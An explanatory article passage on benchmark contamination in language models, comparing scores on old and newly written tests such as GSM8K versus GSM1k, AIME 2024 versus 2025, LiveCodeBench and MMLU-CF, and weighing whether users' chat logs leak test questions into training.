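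Size probably explains part of the difference, because it mattered among Schaeffer and colleagues' models too. The pattern is less tidy among models that can already reason well. Wang and colleagues took four such models and trained each of them only on half of every benchmark, with solutions, for seven passes:

| Model | Parameters | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 54.4 | 57.1 |
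| OpenThinker3-7B (15K) | 7 billion | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 59.8 | 69.2 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gained more than four times as much as the first 7-billion-parameter model, so a model's earlier training evidently matters as well as its size. When Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary examples in with the test questions, the 8-billion model's average rose to only 55.3 instead of 60.1. This is consistent with dilution weakening contamination, and test questions are far more diluted in a chat log than they were in this experiment.

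After training on half the questions, the models also became more confident in their answers to the other half, by a similar amount. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had absorbed knowledge and ways of reasoning that carry over to similar questions. Spiesberger and colleagues saw a similar carryover in accuracy on reasoning puzzles. If leaked questions also help with unseen ones, a model's score will rise on a fresh replica as well as on the old test, and the gap between the two scores will understate the leak's effect.

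Forgetting reduces the effect of contamination, mostly when the leak comes early. Wang and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues, who found that the inflation in benchmark scores shrinks as pre-training continues.

Fine-tuning left much less opportunity for forgetting. Wang and colleagues gave the Qwen model that had trained on half of each benchmark four more passes of training on ordinary examples, and its average score barely changed, from 47.2 to 47.5. After short reinforcement learning on new problems, it still scored 45.5, compared with 40.5 for a clean model that had gone through the same two stages.

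A question from a chat log is more likely to have a lasting effect on a model if a developer uses it in post-training, as DeepSeek says it may do with users' input, than if a crawler collects it from a shared link for pre-training. Post-training data contains fewer other examples, a stronger model may have written the question's solution, and less training follows.

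## New copies of a school maths test

In 2024 the leading AI models did about as well on a newly written copy of GSM8K as on GSM8K itself, while some smaller models scored up to 8 points lower. This partly supports the argument's fifth claim, that scores fall on new copies because of chat logs, but memorised questions explain only part of the pattern. The comparison also can't detect the effect of practice on similar problems, which is mostly what pupils' chats would add to the training data.

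The replica gap is a model's score on the old test minus its score on the new one. If the tests are equally hard and the model has seen neither, the gap should be close to zero.

### Writing 1,205 problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, introduced the new test, GSM1k. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, and spent about $180,000 on people to write, solve and check the problems. Some of GSM8K's writers had started from GPT-3 drafts, but GSM1k's writers could not use a chatbot at all. Each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, using only the four basic operations. One problem asks at what price Lee should sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24. (The answer is $44.)

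The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and Scale AI removed any problem where the two answers differed, leaving 1,419. A final audit reduced these to 1,375. The answers to the remaining problems still tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, and models have more trouble with large numbers, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to match the spread of answer sizes.

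Three checks suggested that the two tests were similar. In the first, 19 people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick the one GSM1k problem from sets of five, where the other four came from GSM8K. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, which is close enough to the 20% expected from guessing that the difference could easily be chance.

In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier, but a trial this small could miss a modest difference in either direction.

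The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have trained on GSM8K. They did about equally well on both tests. This is weak evidence that the tests are equally hard, because the largest GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and scores that low could be similar even if one test were harder.

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap could still come from imperfect matching, or from a model having adapted to GSM8K's style. It proposes checking whether a classifier can tell the two sets of problems apart using only superficial features. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked.

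### Which gaps are larger than chance

Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models on both sets. Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did better on GSM8K than on the new set. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini showed little or no sign of it.

A gap of a few points can arise by chance, because each test is only a sample of the problems that people could have written. Mistral Medium got 79.0% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions right and 75.5% of GSM1k's 1,205, a gap of 3.5 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is

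> √(0.790 × 0.210 / 1,319 + 0.755 × 0.245 / 1,205) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. About twice the standard error on either side gives a 95% range of 0.2 to 6.8 points. The model probably did have an advantage on the old questions, but it could have been tiny.

The next table gives the same calculation for other models. The last column shows the gap with a different prompt. The standard prompt began with five solved problems from GSM8K's training set, and the other had eight from outside GSM8K.

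| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap, with 95% margin | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 ± 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 ± 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 ± 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 ± 2.8 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 ± 3.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 ± 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 ± 2.8 | −1.7 |
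| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 ± 3.0 | −0.6 |

With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models in the full results did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k by more than the margin of error, and two did better on GSM1k by more than the margin. Chance alone would produce one or two in each direction. With the other prompt, the counts were 12 and one. We can be fairly confident that some models had an advantage on the old test, but much less confident about which ones, because only five exceeded the margin with both prompts.

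The evidence is stronger for Phi than for Mistral. Changing the prompt reduced the average gap from 3.8 points to 2.3 for the six Phi models, and from 2.3 to 0.9 for the ten Mistral models.

The marking software took the last number in each reply as the answer, so a model could solve a problem and still lose the mark. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people picked out the final answers, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on GSM1k, compared with 82.4% when software did so. That difference is larger than any gap in the study. Such errors partly cancel out when they affect both tests equally, and Zhang and colleagues found no major change in their results when people extracted the answers for a selection of models.

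The first version of the study reported gaps of up to 13 points on 1,250 problems. For the final version, Zhang and colleagues used 1,205 problems and raised the limit on each answer from 256 to 1,000 tokens, because some models had reached the limit before finishing. The researchers didn't say how much each change contributed to the smaller gaps.

A gap can also appear in a model that is unlikely to have seen the test. *Excess Separability* treats the Pythia models as a control because their training data predates GSM8K's wide circulation. With the second prompt, Pythia-12B got 4.9% of GSM8K right and 3.0% of GSM1k, a difference beyond the usual margin. This may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many models, or to a small difference between the tests.

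### Memory and other causes

To find out whether leaked questions caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model could predict the text of GSM8K. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it has read the baker problem many times, it should give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The measure is

> (1 / number of characters) × sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)

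Dividing by the number of characters makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently.

Models that predicted GSM8K better tended to have larger gaps. The abstract reports a Spearman r² of 0.36, which would mean that the ranking on one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranking on the other. But the analysis section gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which would lower that share to 13%. Another correlation in the study, a Kendall's τ of 0.29, fits the lower figure better. Either way, most of the variation comes from something else.

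Several models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B was the worst at predicting GSM8K and its instruction-trained version the best, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma maths models predicted GSM8K well but had almost no gap. Their developers had searched the training data and found a very small number of GSM8K examples, so a few leaked questions evidently don't necessarily raise a score.

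Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had the opposite result. It predicted GSM8K's text relatively poorly but had a gap of more than 7 points with both prompts. Its training used synthetic data to reward individual reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these rewards passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the model seeing the questions.

Developers can also create a gap by choosing among saved versions of a model. If they test ten versions on GSM8K and release the one that scores highest, its score may be partly due to luck on those particular questions, and that luck won't carry over to GSM1k. This can happen even if no test items entered the training data, through chat logs or any other route.

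Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have been more careful about contamination, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

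Strong models also have little room for a gap. If a model always answers memorised questions correctly, and those questions are no harder or easier than the rest, then

> gap ≈ share of old questions memorised × share of new questions answered wrongly

Phi-2 got about half of the GSM1k questions wrong, so memorising 8.9% of GSM8K, the share found in LMSYS-Chat-1M, would produce a gap of about 4.4 points between its scores on the two tests. GPT-4o got only 7.1% wrong, so memorising the same share would produce a gap of 0.6 points, below its margin of 2.0. It would have to memorise more than a quarter of GSM8K for the gap to exceed that margin.

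The companies with the most popular chatbots had some of the smallest gaps, but this does not rule out contamination from chat logs. Their models were so good at school maths that GSM1k could not have revealed a modest leak.

### The same problems with new numbers

An easier way to get new questions is to change the names and numbers in old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, 5,000 questions in all. A template for the baker problem would have *x* trays of *y* rolls and *z* rolls sold, where *z* must be smaller than *x* times *y*.

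The steps stay the same, so a model that has learned how to solve the baker problem keeps that advantage and loses only what it gained from remembering the numbers or the answer. GSM1k is therefore the stricter test.

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the original 100 questions to 79.1%, and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, but GPT-4o only fell from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues named contamination as a possible cause, but their broader main conclusion was that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

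Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) challenged this in an ICLR Blogposts article, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, arguing that 100 questions are too few. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the drop in Phi-3.5-mini's score is within that margin.

They also found that the new numbers could make the problems harder. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. If the other templates had the same flaw, it could explain most of Phi-3.5-mini's drop. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated effect was under 1 percentage point.

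Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results are not statistically significant under these critics' assumptions. They had treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as a fixed number, while the critics treated it as a sample with its own error. Neither approach is ideal, because the old and new questions come in groups that share a template. A hard template is likely to be hard with any numbers, so comparing scores within each template removes the variation caused by differences in difficulty between templates.

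Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, made that comparison with 20 of the open models. Eight showed a statistically significant change. The new questions used larger numbers overall, and four of the eight changes were no longer significant after accounting for this. In a separate check, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop with any of the four alternative prompts. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training. Those patterns could include memorised GSM8K questions, but two models out of 20 do not amount to a general fall in scores.

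The best-known part of *GSM-Symbolic* is even weaker evidence of contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to the problems, such as the fact that five of a boy's kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five kiwis, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. But a model could make this kind of mistake whether or not it had seen the original question.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the altered problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting details for 945 questions. The models' scores again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then checked the details and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On those questions, scores fell by at most 2 points, no more than chance could explain. The models seem to have struggled mostly with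 ambiguous questions, although 117 is a small sample and a second AI checker would have kept about three times as many.

### Practice that leaves no gap

Suppose three models can each solve 60% of school word problems. One memorises a fifth of GSM8K, another practises on 100,000 similar problems, and the third does both. If the practice raises a model's ability to 80%, their scores are:

| Training | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
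|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises a fifth of GSM8K | 68% | 60% | 8 |
| Practises on similar problems | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Both | 84% | 80% | 4 |

Practice on similar problems raises GSM8K scores the most, but it leaves no gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores, and it halves the gap that memorising causes. Comparing the two scores could therefore fail to show the main effect of pupils' chats, which would add similar homework to training data far more often than GSM8K's own questions.

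Researchers disagree about whether to call such practice contamination or learning. A model that can solve new school problems has learned to solve them, however it was trained. Zhang and colleagues stress that Phi-2, despite its gap, solved over half of GSM1k, about as much as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes experiments that compare contaminated models with a "clean" one that had trained on 660 questions from GSM8K's training set. By that standard, practice is legitimate as long as it excludes the test questions.

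*DCR* (2025) speculates that small models gained more from the variety of GSM8K's 7,470 or so training questions than from memory, while models with 7 billion parameters or more relied more on remembering what they had seen. If so, the same leak could raise a small model's score mainly through practice and a larger model's mainly through recall of the answers, which is a reason to separate the two effects.

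The case for calling it contamination depends on readers taking a GSM8K score as evidence of a wider ability to reason, which practice on one kind of problem may not provide. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems that each had one extra condition. The model improved slightly on new problems of that kind and got worse on problems with two extra conditions.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether a model can help with a child's maths homework, and practising on maths homework is a legitimate way to learn to do that. The other is which of two models reasons better. Unequal practice makes that comparison unfair, and a zero gap on GSM1k doesn't show that the practice was equal.

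### After the replica became public

Zhang and colleagues planned to keep GSM1k secret until June 2025, or until three open models built on different base models reached 95%. The first version of the paper set the latest date as the end of 2025. Anyone can now get the questions and answers from Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face. A model trained since the release may have been trained on both tests, and the gap between its scores could be zero because both had leaked.

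To test GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, the researchers had to send even the secret version of the test to those models' providers through their APIs. They believed that providers do not normally train on such data, but as a precaution they kept back a few questions that had passed every check. If a later model did much better on the questions they had sent than on the ones they had kept, a leak would be the likely reason.

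That safeguard could detect only a large leak. At most 170 problems passed the final audit but were left out of GSM1k. Even if the researchers kept all of them, a model with a true accuracy of 90% could by chance score almost 5 points higher or lower on them than on the full test.

Scale AI retired its GSM1k leaderboard in January 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6%. No one appears to have published a comparison of GSM8K and GSM1k scores for the leading models of 2026. Such a comparison would show little, because a model that solves 97% of the GSM1k problems can score at most 3 points higher on GSM8K.

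GSM8K also no longer separates the strongest models. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored 95.2% and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 95.1%. Models may be unable to reach 100%, because a few of GSM8K's official answers are probably wrong. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats grade-school maths as a solved benchmark for the strongest models.

GSM8K still has some use for testing small models, whose scores leave more room for contamination to raise them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* showed that a recent base model could recite most of GSM8K. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looked for subtler traces of contamination in four open models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Its method compares how well a model predicts a question with and without other questions from the same test in the prompt. The added questions normally improve the prediction. If they make it worse, the model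 may already have memorised the question it is predicting.

By this measure, the share of suspect GSM8K questions ranged from 21.2% for Gemma-2-2B to 78.1% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. The share was zero for an altered copy in which the arithmetic symbols had new meanings, and the researchers took this to confirm that the original had leaked. But the copy is a poor control, because examples would help any model with it by showing what the unfamiliar symbols mean. A better comparison is iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems, on which every model stayed below 10%.

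## New exam papers and new coding problems

Exam and coding benchmarks also show gaps between old and new problems, but not consistently. Many models score 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than their results on the 2025 exam papers would predict, but they have a much smaller gap on a less famous maths contest. Some coding models do much worse on LeetCode problems published after their training ended, but their scores on AtCoder problems hold fairly steady. These comparisons are rougher than the one with GSM1k, which was written to match the older problems, because a new exam paper may be harder than the last one.

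### A new paper every year

Each February, American pupils sit two new AIME papers of 15 problems each. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guesses are rarely right. According to *USA*, pupils sat the 2025 papers on February 6 and 12. A model released before then could have trained on the 2024 papers but not on the 2025 ones.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this natural experiment in *MathArena*, which tests models on maths contests within hours or days of publication, with four attempts at each problem. To allow for changes in difficulty, they also compared human contestants' scores across the two years. If the score needed to beat 90% of contestants fell from 10 to 9, for example, they would expect a model at that level to drop by about one problem too.

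Many models did better on AIME 2024 than this adjustment predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, exceeded its predicted score by about 40 points, or 12 of the 30 problems. The difference was much smaller on HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Balunovic and colleagues think HMMT is less prominent and therefore less likely to be in training data.

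With only 30 problems a year, a single model's scores could differ between years by as much as 25 points by chance. Testing 50 models only partly reduces this uncertainty, because they all face the same 60 problems. If the 2024 papers happened to suit models better than people, every model would look contaminated, and the human results would not correct for it. This could well happen, since models do worse at geometry and combinatorics than at algebra. But such a difference between the papers can't easily explain the result for QwQ-32B-Preview, which stood out from other models on the same problems.

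Most of the leading models' ability carried over to the new exam papers. OpenAI's o1, released two months before the 2025 AIME, solved 81.7% of it, and o3-mini, released less than a week before, solved 86.7% at its highest setting. The top 1% of human contestants scored 84.4%.

Even a new exam paper may contain questions similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar questions for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Of the eight AIME matches, six were on Mathematics Stack Exchange, where people answer each other's maths questions, one was on Quora and one was on the tutoring site Wyzant.

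Some of these are similar questions, not copies. One is about five-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 5 once, while the AIME problem is about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8. Balunovic and colleagues judged that the matches were mostly easier problems and didn't affect the overall results. Still, people had asked strangers for help with questions much like those in a later exam. They can now ask a chatbot instead of a forum, so chat logs may contain near-copies of future exam problems.

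### Finishing a question from its opening words

A more direct way to test whether a model knows an old exam paper is to show it part of a question and see if it completes the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Alibaba's Qwen models in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

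The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 48.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

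A word-for-word match is strong evidence of memorisation when a model is given only 60% of a problem, but weaker evidence when it is given more. When the models were given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of them and Llama 10%, presumably because the ending of a maths problem is often easy to guess. ERNIE recited no complete MATH-500 problem but most of GSM8K, so which benchmark has leaked most depends on the model.

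Comparing scores from a single run could have missed the signs of contamination. In one run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four AIME 2024 problems and five from AIME 2025, so it seemed to do no better on the older papers. But when it saw only the first 40% of each problem, it still answered four of the 2024 problems correctly and none of the 2025 ones. Averaged over 16 runs with the full problems, it scored 18.3% on the 2024 papers and 6.9% on the 2025 papers.

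Wu and colleagues also built a test that no model could have seen, RandomCalculation, to find out why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. Either the model was so good at maths that almost any training helped, or the training was bringing out answers it had memorised. RandomCalculation consists of arithmetic expressions that a program puts together at random, with 1,000 problems of each length from 1 to 20 steps.

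The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be paid. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead:

> reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct answer. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If the correct answer is 50 and the model's answer is 50.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.004, or about 0.8.

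The model improved steadily with these rewards but made no reliable progress with random ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that its gains on MATH-500 had come from memory. The comparison only partly supports this, because random arithmetic is a different task from competition maths and the two experiments used different rewards. Some of the gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the answer format. Before this training, the model scored 50.6% with the standard chat formatting and 72.2% without it. The completed questions are better evidence that MATH-500 had leaked.

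### Replacing MMLU

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a contamination-free replacement for MMLU. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites and filtered them down to 20,000, half of them public and half secret. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but 73.4% on the secret half.

Leaked questions explain at most part of that 14.6-point gap, because the researchers deliberately chose harder questions, then reworded each one, shuffled its options, and in about half the cases replaced one option with "None of the other choices". The table shows how three models did at each step.

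| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0 | 71.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU-CF questions before changes | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| After rewording | 78.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| After shuffling the options as well | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| After replacing options as well | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

More than half of GPT-4o's gap, 8.2 points, existed before any changes to the questions. That part could come from harder questions, leaked MMLU items or both. Replacing answer options added another 4.5 points to the gap, but this makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. Rewording and shuffling shouldn't make much difference to a person who knows the subject, and they lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points and the other two models' scores by 2.0 and 2.5. Those drops are the closest thing here to a measure of memorised wording, although they come from web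 questions, not MMLU.

The split into public and secret halves may prove more useful. Before publication, 96% of the score differences between the halves were below 1 point. If a later model scores clearly higher on the public half, a difference in difficulty can't be the reason. With 10,000 questions in each half, a gap of about 1.2 points would rule out chance for a model like GPT-4o.

The 2026 audit *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and two GPT-4o rewrites of each, one in different words and one with indirect descriptions in place of key names. The models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded versions and 54.5% on the indirect ones.

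These results are hard to trust. The audit gives the average drop for indirect versions as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4o scored 58.8%, far below its usual MMLU result. Difficult subjects in the sample, such as law, may explain some of this, but the marking probably also missed many correct answers. GPT-4o also did better on its own reworded versions than on the originals.

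In a further experiment, the audit hid a wrong option or a word in the question and asked the models to fill it in. By this test, 72.5% of the questions looked memorised. But a model can often work out what is missing without having seen the question before. In the invented question about a firm's current ratio, where the answer is 1.5, a model could produce the wrong option 0.67 by dividing the wrong way round. To measure how often this happens, the audit would need to run the same test on unpublished questions.

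The audit also estimates that contamination raised MMLU scores by about 4 points. This estimate is the product of accuracy, the share of questions found online, and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than a measured gain.

A new exam can't reveal a gap in scores without an old one to compare it with. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) gave 38 models 60 unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics, and their average accuracy was 58.7%. The problems might be harder than those in older economics tests, so this score is weak evidence about contamination. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to each problem, accuracy fell by about 12 points, so models can evidently lose that much on an altered question without having memorised the original.

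### Coding problems by month

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) used publication dates to look for contamination in coding. The researchers collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, including 235 from LeetCode and 267 from AtCoder. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and the researchers plotted accuracy by the month of the contest. If a model had memorized the older problems, its accuracy should fall around the time its training data ended.

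On LeetCode problems, several models showed such a fall. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model scored about 60% on problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September, which Jain and colleagues give as the month of its release. GPT-4o did worse on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its training cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

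On AtCoder, all the models' scores stayed fairly level, except possibly in May and June 2023. Job seekers practise on LeetCode, so the difference between the two sites fits the idea that interview questions leak more, but it doesn't show how they leaked. The fall in DeepSeek's scores was already present in the base model, before post-training, and Jain and colleagues think the pre-training data included competition problems.

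LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so a monthly score could easily move by 20 points by chance. Newer problems could also be harder, but that should lower every model's score in the same month, and DeepSeek's model, GPT-4o and Codestral fell at different times, each close to its own release or the end of its training data. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, so all the problems were new to it, and its score did not change drastically from month to month. If the LeetCode problems had become much harder that autumn, its score should have fallen too.

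Jain and colleagues also compared scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. A small DeepSeek model got 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy problems. The new problems may be harder, which could explain lower scores but not why some models changed rank. CodeQwen and another small DeepSeek model beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but finished more than 20 points behind it on the easy problems. Most models with this pattern were open models fine-tuned for coding. One likely cause is that training sets such as Evol CodeAlpaca are full of exercises like those in HumanEval.

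*InteractBench* (2026), a more recent test, found no sudden fall in scores. It uses contest problems that hide some of the information at the start, which makes them harder than typical interview questions. It reports results for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each year, the researchers averaged a model's scores on all problems from that year or later, and these averages changed only gradually.

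However, this method can make a sudden fall in scores look gradual. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems from each of four years and 60% of those from a fifth year, which came after its training. With equal numbers of problems each year, the averages from each year onward would be 76%, 75%, 73%, 70% and 60%. Plotting each year separately would show the sudden 20-point fall.

### When the fall disappears

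A more serious weakness of date-based tests is that the result can depend on how the questions are worded. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program would still solve each one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the newer problems in their original wording, but neither showed a clear drop on the newer ones after the rewrite.

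The researchers found something similar with research papers in maths and physics. They had o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions from papers with known publication dates, and eight models scored about 2 points higher, on average, on questions from papers published after their training. When the researchers instead blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the newer papers. On abstracts from an earlier study's papers, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on the newer ones.

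Even questions based on text known to be in the training data can be hard to trace back to that text. Zhang, Dev and colleagues took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for questions that o4-mini had written from the same papers. They therefore warn that steady scores don't rule out contamination.

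Their LiveCodeBench result makes a fall more convincing as a sign of leaked questions, though. If the newer problems had simply been harder, the rewritten ones should have been harder too, and the fall should have remained. Its disappearance suggests that the models had recognised the wording of the older problems. (Rewriting might also have made the newer problems easier to understand, which would have the same effect.)

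Like GSM1k, date-based tests miss the effect of practice on similar questions. A model trained on thousands of LeetCode problems may solve next month's problems because they require a familiar method. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate type of contamination, which remains even when researchers write new questions after the training date.

### Which family has the largest gap

The raw gaps can't be used to rank the three families because, as with GSM1k, a model that solves most of the new questions can't score much higher on the old ones. Memorising a fifth of an old test would add only 2 points to the old-test score of a model that solves 90% of new school maths problems, but 13 points for one that solves a third of new AIME problems.

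Dividing each gap by the share of new questions the model gets wrong gives a rough estimate of how much the model has memorised. The table gives this estimate for some models with visible gaps.

| Comparison | Model | Score on new or altered questions | Gap | Estimated share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and GSM1k | Yi-6B-Chat | 35.7 | 8.0 | 12% |
| GSM8K and GSM1k | Phi-2 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 13% |
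| MMLU-CF, before and after rewording and shuffling | GPT-4o | 77.9 | 1.9 | 9% |
| MMLU-CF, before and after rewording and shuffling | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8 | 2.0 | 5% |
| LiveCodeBench, up to and after January 2024 | Codestral | 28.3 | 8.2 | 11% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 33.3 | About 40 | About 60% |

Excluding QwQ-32B-Preview, the estimates range from 5% to 13%, and the errors in the underlying scores are large enough to account for most of that spread. The estimates also assume that old and new questions are equally hard, apart from the adjustment for AIME, and that a model always gets a memorised question right. The table omits models with no visible gap, such as GPT-4o on GSM1k and GPT-4 Turbo on LeetCode. A fair ranking would require testing the same models on matched old and new tests in all three families.

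Comparisons within a family are more reliable, because they involve the same models and similar tasks. AIME had a larger gap than HMMT, and LeetCode had a larger gap than AtCoder. In both cases, more people study from the source with the larger gap. Training on chat logs would produce this pattern if students and job seekers were pasting the questions into chatbots, but so would training on web pages alone, because popular questions also have more copies on the web.

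## Separating chat logs from other sources of leaked questions

No one has yet shown that a model's benchmark score rose because its developer trained on users' chats. A gap between scores on old and new questions, like the one some models have between GSM8K and GSM1k, suggests a leak but doesn't show how it happened. In the clearest case from 2026, a base model from Baidu reproduced most of three benchmarks from memory. The details suggest that the text came from copied dataset files, and students have little reason to paste any of those three benchmarks into a chatbot.

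### What each route should leave behind

Apart from chat logs, test questions can enter training data through copied dataset files, web pages that contain the questions or their solutions, and synthetic questions that a language model wrote to imitate a benchmark. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark on purpose. The table lists the trace each route would likely leave.

| Route | What the training data contains | Likely trace in the model |
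|---|---|---|
| Dataset file | The whole test in order, with reference answers | Recites questions in file order, including typing errors |
| Web pages | Single questions, often with a website's own solution | Knows widely copied questions best |
| Synthetic questions | Questions of the same kind, a few of them near-copies | Does well on fresh replicas too and recites little |
| Deliberate tuning | Practice on the test's format, or feedback from its grader | Loses points when a task changes slightly |
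| Testers' chats | Batches of questions in the test's own formatting | Knows nearly all of a benchmark or none of it |
| Students' chats | Scattered questions with requests and corrections | Knows popular practice questions best |

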